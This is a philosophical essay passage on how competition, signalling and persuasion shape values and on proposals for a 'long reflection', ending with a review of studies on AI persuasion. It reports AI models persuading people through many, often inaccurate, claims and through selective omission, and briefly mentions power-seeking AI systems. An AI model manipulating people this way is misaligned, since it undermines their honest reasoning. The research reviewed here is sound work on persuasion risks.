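Real doctrines come closest to being epistemic black holes when they include what Ranalli calls epistemically insulating content, such as a rule that only wicked people have doubts. But people leave even the strict sects that teach such doctrines, so a true epistemic black hole remains speculative. Both the ownership objection and the reliability objection would clearly apply to one, because the people inside would have lost the ability to correct themselves, which the believers in large families still had.

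### Races and locusts

Competition can also shape the future through what people do to win. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished races that all parties would rather avoid from contests in which good values are themselves a disadvantage. He thinks people too often confuse the two, although they need different remedies.

Suppose several civilizations are racing to settle the universe. Each uses up enormous resources to arrive before the others, although they would all prefer to travel slowly and share what they find. Two countries in an arms race are in the same position if both would rather spend the money on hospitals. Such a race leaves everyone worse off, so everyone has a reason to want an enforceable agreement to stop it. These agreements are hard to reach, but Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make them easier.

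The other problem would remain even if people were excellent at making agreements. At first sight, good values need not be a disadvantage. Suppose one party wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with paper clips. Both need resources first, so the first party can copy every successful move its rival makes and behave differently only at the end. Paul Christiano calls the idea that this is generally possible the *strategy-stealing assumption*.

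The assumption fails if a rival cares only about growing and consuming as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like", a term he came to regret because it makes their holders sound like pests. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy couldn't do the same without destroying what she was competing for. She also couldn't negotiate a slower race with the locust, as she could with the collector of paper clips, because the locust values the race itself.

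It is uncertain whether waste on this scale would ever bring an advantage, since that depends on the physics of space travel and on whether a galaxy is easier to defend than to attack. But good values can also lose in more ordinary ways. Someone who refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that relies on lying. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. And someone who stops to ask whether her plans cause suffering will move more slowly than someone who never thinks to ask. This last disadvantage is the most troubling for any attempt to reflect on values, because it means that people who reflect may lose to people who don't.

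One reply is that selection favours patience. Tomasik quotes Christiano's 2013 argument that people who care about the distant future will save more, and perhaps have more children, than people who care mainly about themselves now. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and earn 5 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends two-fifths of the return, so her wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. After a century, the one who reinvests everything owns about 87 per cent of their combined wealth. If altruists are more patient than egoists, they could come to control most of the world's resources without persuading or coercing anyone.

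This shows that selection need not favour selfishness, but not that it favours good values. As Forethought points out, a patient person may be devoted to a misguided ideology, or to her own comfort a thousand years from now. Tomasik adds that powerful egoists can plan ahead too, particularly if they expect very long lives, and he expects altruism to survive only as a minority value.

Anyone who plans to gather power now and use it well later also has to make sure that her successors still share her values when the time comes, and this takes effort. A ruler who insists on loyalty to his own ideals may hesitate to found distant colonies, because they might break away. That risk would not deter a ruler who is happy for any of his people's descendants to flourish, whatever they believe. Competition may therefore favour people who care less about what their successors value, and as they spread,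 values would change more freely.

If good values are at a disadvantage against locusts, the only reliable remedy is to keep locusts from arising or becoming powerful. That might mean forbidding people to create beings with certain values, or limiting how fast anyone may reproduce, build weapons or settle new places. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this. He also finds it frightening, and he is right to, because an authority strong enough to suppress every competitive set of values could also suppress dissent or make everyone the same.

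He also warns against assuming that a world of locusts would be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, so they would probably be very intelligent, and nobody knows whether beings that intelligent could lack consciousness. Their world might also have constant variety, as nature does. Still, most people who care about kindness to the weak would find little of it there, since the weak have nothing to offer in return.

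### Drift in the norms of argument

Values can also change because people want to be admired. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, suggests that beliefs work partly like clothes, as a way to show intelligence or loyalty. A student might start to call a certain kind of evidence naive because the cleverest people in her department do. Once everyone says this, it no longer makes anyone look clever, so ambitious people look for something new to say. Opinion keeps changing, as fashion does, without necessarily moving in any particular direction.

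Signalling differs from memetic selection, which consistently favours ideas with properties that help them spread, such as simplicity or emotional force. Signalling rewards whatever currently distinguishes the right people from the rest, so an opinion can be impressive in one decade and embarrassing in the next.

Dai worries most about drift in norms of reasoning, such as whether people may dismiss an argument because of who made it. Unlike drift in hemlines, this drift can impair people's ability to evaluate the change, because they will judge the new norms by those same norms and may find nothing wrong. Dai sees signs of deterioration on both the left and the right of American politics, and also blames new technologies, such as cable news and social media, that disrupted older habits of discussion without anyone intending it.

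Christiano replied that there is little evidence that societies permanently decline in this way. Dai conceded that direct evidence is hard to get, since nobody can observe the distant future, but thought the present decline was severe enough to worry about. The history of fashion doesn't clearly support either view. Clothing fashions have often been absurd, but cold weather limits how absurd a winter coat can become. Whether norms of reasoning have a similar limit depends on how much people suffer when they reason badly.

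Dai suspects that competition has often set the limit. On this view, some societies found good norms of inquiry more or less by chance, and those norms spread because other societies were conquered, feared conquest or wanted the same standard of living. If so, people safe from all competition might gradually lose the norms that make reflection worthwhile.

### The case for more selection

The economist Robin Hanson goes further and argues that the main danger to our values is too little selection. Imagine a town where bakers learn their recipes by copying one another, with small mistakes. As long as customers can go elsewhere, bakeries with bad recipes close and the mistakes disappear with them. If the town then guarantees every baker an income, the mistakes accumulate. The bread gets worse without any baker intending it, and after a few generations nobody remembers how it used to taste.

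Hanson thinks something similar is happening to whole cultures. Selection among cultures gave humans many of their abilities and norms, and it was most powerful in areas of life that people tend to condemn. Forager norms required sharing and forbade factions, but the people who gained most praised the norms while quietly conspiring with their allies. Hanson thinks this is largely how humans became so clever. War drove the evolution of farming societies, and capitalism has driven that of industrial ones. Hanson calls these areas of life "evil", in quotation marks because he means a social concept that may not guide his own choices.

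Wealth, health and peace have since weakened these pressures, so people can now follow habits that would have ruined their ancestors. Where businesses are not in charge and pressure to conform is strong, Hanson expects culture to drift into *maladaptation*, habits that leave a society less able to sustain itself. If this continues, our civilization may shrink and give way to insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, who may not care about preserving much of what we value.

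Hanson's argument is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to protect present values from competition, because he denies that those values would otherwise stay the same. A world government set up in 1900 to defend the values of its time would have defended many that most people now reject. If it had allowed values to change, it would have ended up defending whatever replaced them. Hanson concludes that the only way to preserve something unusual, such as open inquiry, is to make it part of a way of life that can survive competition. For him, this means letting capitalism run most things, for instance by having investors pay parents to raise children who will be profitable.

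The least convincing step is from "adaptive" to "worth having". Slavery and conquest were adaptive for a very long time, at least for slaveholders and conquerors. Selection works against a society that misunderstands disease, because its members die. A society that is wrong about whether chickens matter faces no similar pressure, since chickens can't reward people who treat them well. So selection can correct some mistakes about how the world works, but it is a poor guide to what people should care about once they have survived.

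Hanson also needs to show that recent changes in values are mostly drift. When people quickly change their views about slavery or the position of women, they may be moving away from values that keep a society going, or they may be thinking about the question properly for the first time. Both would appear in Price's transmission term, and falling birth rates do not show which is happening, because a society could be right about women's freedom and still have too few children to last.

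But that possibility supports Hanson's more modest point that a value, however good, will disappear if the people who hold it leave no successors and persuade nobody else, as has nearly happened to the Shakers' values. He is also right that people protected from selection won't necessarily be guided by reasons, since they might follow fashion instead. The bakers with guaranteed incomes could still make good bread, but they would need some other way to find out when it was bad, such as customers who complain or an old recipe book that nobody is allowed to alter.

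## Separating a long reflection from competition

Advocates of a long reflection want people to think through questions of value before competition settles them. If the sect with the large families takes over, its view of how much children matter will prevail because of its birth rate, before anyone has finished thinking about the question. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the long reflection the middle stage of a plan for humanity. People would first reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or some equally permanent disaster, to a low level and keep it there. The long reflection would come next. Bold steps that nobody could undo, such as letting people adopt radically new biological forms, would have to wait until it was over.

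*'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes suggestions that the long reflection should take centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (Greaves and colleagues), or perhaps a million years (the philosopher William MacAskill). In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and compares this to spending a few minutes thinking about your values before you choose a career. If civilization could last a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of its future as seven hours is of an 80-year life.

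MacAskill favors such a long delay mainly because thoughtful people have often been confident and badly wrong. Aristotle worked hard on ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably make mistakes just as serious, so MacAskill wants them to keep as many options open as possible. He thinks it would be reckless even to tell a very capable AI system to find out what is right and then do it.

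A long reflection would not require everyone to become a philosopher. Ord writes that life and progress in most areas would continue, and he compares the period to the Renaissance. But Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, doubts that a long and careful reflection is the most likely future. He argues that if wise, open-minded altruists ever controlled the world, people would already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. The difficulty is reaching that point while other people are competing.

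### Pausing the competition

Christiano's two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. The agreement would have to cover not only fighting but also any development that could give one side an advantage later. For example, if their economies started at the same size and Bob's grew by 2 per cent a year while Alice's stood still, his would be about seven times as large as hers after a century.

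While it lasted, a strict pause would remove two of the worst influences on what people come to value. Nobody could conquer anyone else, and no group could take over by growing richer or, if the pause covered births, by having more children. It would do nothing about memetic selection, since catchy ideas spread in peacetime too. It would also leave in place any values people had already imposed on one another.

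A pause works only if rivals can detect cheating and agree on when to begin. The timing matters because a pause changes the balance of power. A country whose main strength is its army loses more from a ban on fighting than one that is good at diplomacy, so it has a reason to hold out for better terms or to strike first.

Stopping growth might also damage the discussion that the pause is meant to protect. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that when people can't get richer by producing more, they put their effort into politics, where moral arguments are useful weapons. If Bob can enlarge his farm only by taking some of Alice's, he has a strong motive to find a theory of justice under which her land belongs to him. The essay concedes that advocates of a long reflection may not intend to forbid growth, and Ord's comparison with the Renaissance suggests that he doesn't. However,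 allowing growth would leave some of the competition in place.

### Letting AI systems compete

Christiano doesn't dismiss a pause, but thinks it is too uncertain to rely on. His alternative is *decoupling* deliberation from competition, so that the outcome of deliberation does not depend on who wins the competition. Alice and Bob would still compete, but through AI systems that would run their businesses, fight their wars if necessary, and keep them safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob could spend their time thinking. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the influence they had gained.

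People can already separate reflection from competition to a limited extent by competing now and planning to reflect later. But the competition changes them in the meantime. A woman who spends twenty years running election campaigns may find at the end that she cares mostly about winning elections.

If decoupling worked, it would remove the pressure to become the kind of person who wins. Someone who stops to ask whether her plans cause suffering would no longer fall behind people who never ask, because her AI systems would keep working while she thought. She could also give up an ideology that helped her recruit allies. Christiano expects that many people would choose to keep living recognizably human lives, refining their norms and raising children, and would make even welcome changes to themselves slowly.

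Decoupling depends on AI systems that do what their owners want. If the most competitive systems seek power for themselves, Alice will have to build systems like that to keep up with Bob, and will end up competing with them too. Decoupling also relies on something like the strategy-stealing assumption, since Alice's systems can protect her share only if they can match whatever her rivals' systems do.

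Alice's systems also have to act on her wishes in situations she has never considered. Suppose one of them could stop a hostile takeover by spreading a false rumour. She may have no settled view about whether that is acceptable, but she would have to decide by the afternoon. If competition keeps producing new situations, she will keep having to make up her mind in a hurry, which is what she was trying to avoid.

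Even successfully separating a long reflection from competition would leave some influences in place. Alice can't learn from Bob without giving him a chance to manipulate her, and by the time they are ready to make an agreement, one of them may be too powerful to need it. Some people would also gain or lose more than others. Limits on advertising hurt people with money to spend on it, and someone who only wants life to spread through the universe as fast as possible would do better if competition decided everything.

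It is also unclear how much time decoupling would provide. Christiano guesses that each year of delay in settling space would reduce the future's value by about a billionth, so a million-year delay would lose only about 0.1 per cent. But if whoever reaches a star first can keep it, each side has a reason to launch early, and some travellers would soon be too far away to take part in the discussion. Christiano expects a global agreement before that happens. He had imagined ten years or more of ordinary human deliberation, perhaps as much as a generation, which is far less than Ord's centuries. He admits that even this shorter period may be unrealistic.

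### Reflecting inside a model

A prediction of what people would conclude could be ready long before they had finished thinking. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, and a helpful friend who knew this would not just hand him box A. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI system should treat humanity similarly. It would model each person's mind and predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had continued to grow up together. It would then act on the wishes they turned out to share.

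Becoming more like the person one wishes to be can change the result a good deal. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but uses the excuse that Steve needs to be stopped from hurting people. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A version of Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as something Fred really wants.

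Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's future wishes are, *muddle* is how much they contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. He suggests that a strange wish should have more power to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason not to destroy all the cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to fill our lives with them. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system should shut down safely.

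This method would protect the reflection from nearly all outside competition. While the model runs, no one can conquer the imagined thinkers or have more children than they do. But the model starts from the people alive when someone turns it on. If the sect already made up 93 per cent of the population, the model would mostly predict what believers in large families would want. Yudkowsky worries about a similar case, in which 80 per cent of people would still be selfish after extrapolation and would vote to exclude everyone else. He won't add a rule against it, because he thinks programmers who decided the outcome in advance would be taking over the world.

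Someone also has to decide which influences the model includes. Yudkowsky includes social life because people who reflected alone in a padded cell would probably not become wise. But he expects people would want to exclude some of it, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. He wants people's own extrapolated wishes to determine how the extrapolation is done. This has the same problem as self-ratification, since different procedures can each produce people who approve of the procedure that produced them. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers must supply a first version and that different first versions may lead to different stable results, which he doesn't much mind as long as the result is a nice place to live.

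The proposal also makes the demanding technical assumption that its designers would know how to make a very powerful AI system pursue exactly this aim. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious, in which case the designers would have created billions of people to consult them. Forbidding conscious models could bias the predictions, a problem Yudkowsky leaves open.

As a last safeguard, Yudkowsky considers a judge who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the whole project. But even good outcomes may look terrible to people from an earlier time. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many would be appalled that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. The judge has the same kind of veto that the original Gandhi had over the murder pills, and such a veto protects prejudices as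 effectively as pacifism.

Carlsmith avoids the engineering with a thought experiment. He imagines a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience, can travel anywhere in space and time, and has no effect on the real world. The ghost can copy itself, bring in any actual or possible person, and build a civilization. If one ghost wants to try a risky change to its mind, many copies can watch for signs that the change is going wrong. When the ghosts have finished, they report what they have come to value.

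By stipulation, nobody outside can hurry, threaten or outbreed the ghosts, or put any other pressure on them. Carlsmith still wonders whether they would learn to cooperate and to contain dangerous ideas. He would defer to them early on, but with less confidence as they became harder to understand, so he treats them as advisers he may ignore. When a friend worried that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self's values.

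Keeping the final decision in this way preserves the ability to correct course, which might be lost if an AI system acted directly on its predictions. But someone who rejects whatever he can't understand will reject some wisdom along with the corruption. Joe, for example, might reject galaxy Joe's patterns of light even if they really were better than the puppies.

### What it would take to stop irreversible change

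Hanson, who thinks there is too little selection among cultures already, has a separate objection to the long reflection. It concerns what people would have to do to keep their options open for so long:

1. Small choices influence one another, and within a few decades they often add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost.
2. A long reflection would have to prevent changes like these for centuries or more.
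3. That would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few particular disasters, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. It would take a world government.
4. Living under this government would change people's attitudes, and many would come to see a static world of discussion as the ideal one.
5. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could block it.
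6. So the reflection might never end.

Cars are a good example of the first premise. Whole suburbs came to depend on them without anyone deciding that they should. Millions of people bought cars, shops moved to the main roads, and now a town would have to be rebuilt before its residents could live without cars. To prevent changes of this kind, a government would have to supervise a great many ordinary purchases.

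The fifth premise is plausible even if nearly everyone is reasonable. If 200 countries must all agree to end the reflection, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only about 13 per cent. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. The government could instead come up for renewal every fifty years, but people who had grown up under it might renew it for the reason given in the fourth premise. Their approval would then do little to justify the government, by Williams's principle that people's acceptance of a power does not support it if that power produced the acceptance.

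Ord also fears a world government, because it could become totalitarian or fix bad values permanently. He guesses that humanity needs only enough binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson's second premise implies that such rules would not be enough for a long reflection. Ord and Hanson therefore disagree mainly about which changes have to wait.

One reply is that only changes that are irreversible *in principle* need to wait. People could go on building suburbs, because later generations could tear them down, however expensive that was. Hanson objects that if cost doesn't matter, it isn't clear that anything except extinction is irreversible. This is a good objection to the reply as it stands, because a rule that forbade only extinction would allow a dictator to indoctrinate everyone on earth.

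A more workable rule might ban only a few acts, such as sending settlers to other galaxies or building AI systems that would enforce one set of values forever. Inspectors could watch launch sites and large computing centres without monitoring what everyone buys. Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But under a narrow rule, birth rates, fashion and wealth could still change which values prevail during the reflection. A narrower rule needs less government but also gives the reflection less protection from competition.

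Some changes would be hard to postpone under any rule. Research on Alzheimer's disease and other illnesses of old age might lead to treatments that let people live far beyond 120, which would transform society. It is hard to imagine refusing a dying woman the treatment because humanity has not finished thinking about it.

Defenders also point out that most human societies changed very slowly before the Industrial Revolution, and that many people today want less change. This makes a long pause seem more achievable, but it supports Hanson's fear that people would get used to one and keep it.

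Even an endless reflection might be better than extinction or a future in which competition has destroyed everything people care about. Hanson has said he would prefer an unrestricted "Age of Em" to a reflection that never ended. The Age of Em is his name for a world in which software copies of human brains do the work and compete intensely. Many people would prefer the endless reflection. Their disagreement with him is partly about what makes a future good, so an argument about how governments behave won't settle it.

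### Whether thinking needs competition

Protecting a long reflection from competition could do harm even if it required no world government. If Wei Dai is right that competition has kept norms of inquiry sound, those norms could weaken without it.

Christiano is concerned that perfectly separating reflection from competition would let people keep their resources however badly they reasoned. He gives three examples. Alice decides she doesn't care what happens to her resources and never thinks about it. Bob's community has such bad habits of argument that it reaches insane conclusions. Charlie is careless and, given enough time, will lose control of an AI system or drive himself mad. In ordinary life all three would gradually lose influence to more careful people, but with perfect separation each would still decide what to do with a share of the galaxy.

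Christiano and Dai disagree about how common such failures would be. Christiano guesses that people will lose about 10 per cent of the future's potential value through "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent through "hard" ones. He thinks competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his numbers, giving up competition would lose about 5 per cent of the future's value. Dai thinks bad deliberation will probably destroy well over 50 per cent.

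Neither Dai nor Christiano calculated these figures from data. The gap mostly reflects how confident each is that people eventually recover from bad ideas. Dai asks what would make them recover. Christiano thinks the main danger in the easy cases is that someone will lock in a mistaken view before recovering from it, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, at least for a time. For example, a man who joins a strict sect at twenty can leave at forty, unless he ordered his AI systems when he joined never to let him change his mind.

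Dai also wonders why people would bother to deliberate. The signalling behind much of today's argument helps people find jobs, friends and partners. If AI systems provided for everyone, some motives for signalling might disappear, and others, such as the wish for status, might drive the whole discussion. Dai says he has no clear idea of what would happen.

Practical work may also teach people to think carefully. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that engineering rewards people who follow a chain of logic and notice when they are wrong, and that they can then use these habits in moral philosophy. The essay contrasts businesses, which lose money when they ignore reality, with universities, where a scholar's success depends on the opinion of other scholars. The point about habits is plausible, but competition can teach people to think carefully without giving them a reason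 to use the skill for good. Companies can profit from knowing what their customers want even when the product is harmful, as tobacco companies did.

This suggests keeping some kinds of competition and banning others. Christiano would like states to compete by being good places to live rather than by fighting wars. MacAskill similarly proposes fairly free migration during the long reflection, because where people choose to live is some evidence about which societies are better for them. He also wants to stop any culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, perhaps by limiting each country's population.

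*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that these two proposals conflict. The best country would attract the most migrants, reach its limit and close its borders, after which migration would no longer show which country people preferred. Counting migrants can also favour the wrong society. Suppose one country raises many children, who move as adults to a slightly happier country where nobody has children. The childless country would score higher, although it could not survive without the other. Animals and people not yet born can't express a preference by migrating.

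Christiano also suggests that careful people could apply the discipline of competition to themselves by looking for choices that would make them lose in an open contest, then asking whether they endorse those choices anyway. The Shakers, for example, could have noticed that celibacy would eventually leave them with almost no members. They might then have decided that celibacy was a mistake, or that it was worth the loss of members. People who do this use competition as a source of information but still make the decision themselves. The method works only for people who are already willing to question themselves.

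### Where undisturbed reflection would lead

Even if a shield worked perfectly and nobody's conclusions depended on who was winning, people might still disagree. Forethought argues that today's moral agreement is partly a sign of how little anyone has reflected. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles.

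Forethought compares reflection to a walk that is at least partly random, because people don't reflect in straight lines. In a purely random walk, the direction of each step doesn't depend on the steps before it. If two people start together and each take *n* steps of equal length, the average squared distance between them is 2*n*, measured in steps. They will typically be about 14 steps apart after 100 steps each, and about 141 apart after 10,000. A hundred times as much reflection therefore leaves them ten times as far apart, even though neither has interfered with the other.

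The comparison fails if something draws the walkers together. Good reasons might do this if there are moral facts and people can detect them. In an early interview, MacAskill said he hoped that very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct view. If they didn't, he said, he would be more doubtful that there is one.

Idealizing subjectivists have less reason to expect convergence. Forethought points out that correcting factual errors and contradictions leaves many questions open. Two people might agree that the best future is the one with the most happiness and still disagree about which experiences are the happiest, including kinds no one has yet had. They may also differ in how they reflect. One might give up an intuition for a simpler theory, while the other keeps the intuition and complicates the theory. Advanced AI could let each of them simulate billions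 of their own possible reflections from different starting points, but this might only show how widely the results vary.

The order of people's experiences may also affect their values. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, an admirer of the Stoics. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Nobody has manipulated him, but if he had met somebody else first, he might have become a socialist who found Seneca cold. Carlsmith suspects that something similar could be true of an idealized person who eventually reads every book, because the early books will affect how she responds to the later ones.

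Shielding people from competition would also influence them. Gloor, commenting on *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, suggests that many people devote themselves to helping others out of something close to desperation at the state of the world. A long reflection is supposed to begin after the most urgent problems have been dealt with, so someone who grows up during it may never feel that desperation or form the same commitment. Gloor doesn't think this is good or bad in itself, but it means that no setting for reflection is neutral.

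MacAskill has considered a compromise in which some parts of civilization pursue art and ordinary flourishing while others pursue pure bliss. Suppose that after a thousand undisturbed years of reflection, Alice wants art and ordinary flourishing and Bob wants pure bliss. Neither can dismiss the other's values as the work of a manipulator or a conqueror. Each may also suspect that reading books in a different order would have led them to the other's values, as Cohen's twins suspected about their churches.

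## Persuasion among those who reflect and by their AI advisers

If Alice suspects that reading other books first would have given her Bob's values, she has good reason to hear what he has to say. But once they talk, each can influence the other, even if they have paused their competition and AI systems guard their property. Christiano admits that persuasion often fits neither deliberation nor competition. Talking helps Alice and Bob settle disagreements, learn from experiences they haven't had and stay sane. It also lets each of them leave things out, mislead the other or play on the other's fears. Fear of manipulation might even push both to make themselves smarter as fast as possible, with help from AI systems they don't trust. Christiano isn't sure that the problem has a clean solution.

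We can state the worry as an argument:

1. People who reflect together have to be open to one another's arguments.
2. The same openness lets manipulation in.
3. They have no reliable way to tell manipulation from good argument.
4. So no shared reflection can be both open and safe.

Alice and Bob could try to make the first premise false by reflecting separately, perhaps for a very long time. But then Alice would never hear the case for pure bliss from someone who has taken it seriously. Separation might also only postpone the danger, since either could decide while apart to treat the other as an opponent. Christiano suggests they could share detailed records of what they did during the separation, or each join a new community whose origins both trust, but he calls such approaches exotic.

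The first premise therefore seems true, though openness comes in degrees. For example, Alice could read Bob's letters without letting him answer her objections on the spot. Experiments with AI suggest that this would make a considerable difference.

### Why conversation persuades

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and everyone rated the statement again. In two comparisons, conversations were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

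The researchers also told some models to tell stories, for example, and others to appeal to the listener's moral values. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but also tended to be less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, and 78 per cent otherwise. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage they tested would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. However, telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be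 a by-product of making so many claims.

These results support the second premise. The participants responded most to what looked like evidence, as open-minded people should, although people often imagine manipulation as a trick that bypasses the victim's reason. Someone who ignored evidence would have been less likely to be misled by the false claims, but also unable to learn from the true ones.

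AI models are also more persuasive than people who argue for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with several groups of people, who earned bonuses for success. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The table shows how far each group shifted listeners' opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how far it fell short of the AI models.

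| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | Shortfall against AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI seems to have won mainly because it could say more than a person could type in the same time.

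### How Alice could know

A commenter on Christiano's proposal asked how Alice can know whether Bob, or an AI system acting for him, is deliberating in good faith or trying to manipulate her. People seem to be bad at judging even whether someone is telling them the truth. In the 2026 experiments, listeners rated whether their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

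Longer acquaintance with an adviser might help people judge whether to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust an AI adviser that had always been right 67 per cent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent of the time. When nobody told them the answers, the adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that had always been right.

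Alice's situation is more like the second one. If Bob convinces her that pure bliss is worth more than art, nobody can show her an answer sheet afterwards, and an idealizing subjectivist would say there isn't one. But the experiment may exaggerate her difficulty, because the researchers chose questions on which people did no better than guessing, whereas Alice has thought about her values for a thousand years. Advisers who argued for the truth did have some advantage, but only with participants who were already very confident in their answers.

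Alice might not need to know Bob's motives if she can check his arguments. A valid mathematical proof is just as good when it comes from an enemy. Arguments about what matters are harder to check step by step, because much depends on what the speaker leaves out. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an AI system that argued for conspiracy theories while instructed to use only accurate information. The instruction made the system less convincing, but it still increased belief, apparently by emphasizing suggestive facts and omitting context. Bob's argument could similarly mislead Alice even if she checked every sentence and found no error.

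Wei Dai thinks that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving *metaphilosophy*, roughly the problem of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. Alice could then check Bob's arguments about value somewhat as she would check a proof. Until then, any system that filters his arguments for her must rely on someone's untested idea of good reasoning. Dai expects the problem to take at least several decades, judging by related fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. This is one reason he wants a long pause in AI development.

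People can often recognize a bad argument without a theory, just as native speakers can recognize a badly formed sentence without studying grammar. This ability is less reliable against someone who can search for arguments that get past it. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a simple version of such a search. At each turn, one model drafted at least 12 replies and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The procedure did not check whether the chosen reply was a good argument. For two openly available models, it raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points and slightly reduced accuracy.

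The third premise is therefore too strong for factual claims, since people can look those up or wait for results. It may be nearly true for arguments about value. Even so, the conclusion follows only if safety means keeping out all manipulation. A shared reflection could be safe in a weaker sense if people could recover from manipulation they had failed to notice, which depends partly on how long its effects last.

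### What is left of one conversation

Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people from the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

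These were opinions about policies, which people can change without changing their values. A woman who hears that a new railway will cost half as much as she thought may start to support it while caring about the same things as before.

Two other experiments come closer to values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, such as a rule against harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever would produce the best results overall. The researchers used each person's answers to calculate separate scores for the weight given to rules and to results. The two groups started out alike, but after the conversations they differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on rules and 1.0 on results. Two weeks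 later, they still differed by about 0.5 and 0.7.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect extended to questions the chatbots had not discussed. Participants rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. After talking to the first chatbot, people gave more weight to rules, which made them less willing to vote for any of the policies. The second chatbot had no comparable effect, perhaps because people who care about results can still disagree about what a policy's results would be.

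Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. In five minutes of conversation, a chatbot pushed them to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. On average, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, both shifts had grown slightly.

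The evidence for an immediate change is fairly convincing, because ratings hardly moved when people chatted about cats and dogs instead. The evidence that the change lasted is weaker, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. High ratings that the chatbot hadn't tried to change had also fallen by the follow-up.

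In both studies, people later judged the same cases they had discussed, so some may have remembered what they decided. Neither study observed how anyone acted afterwards, so we don't know how strongly the new judgments motivated people. We also don't know what happens to people who talk to the same adviser every day for years. Small lasting effects might add up, level off, or cancel out when people hear other views.

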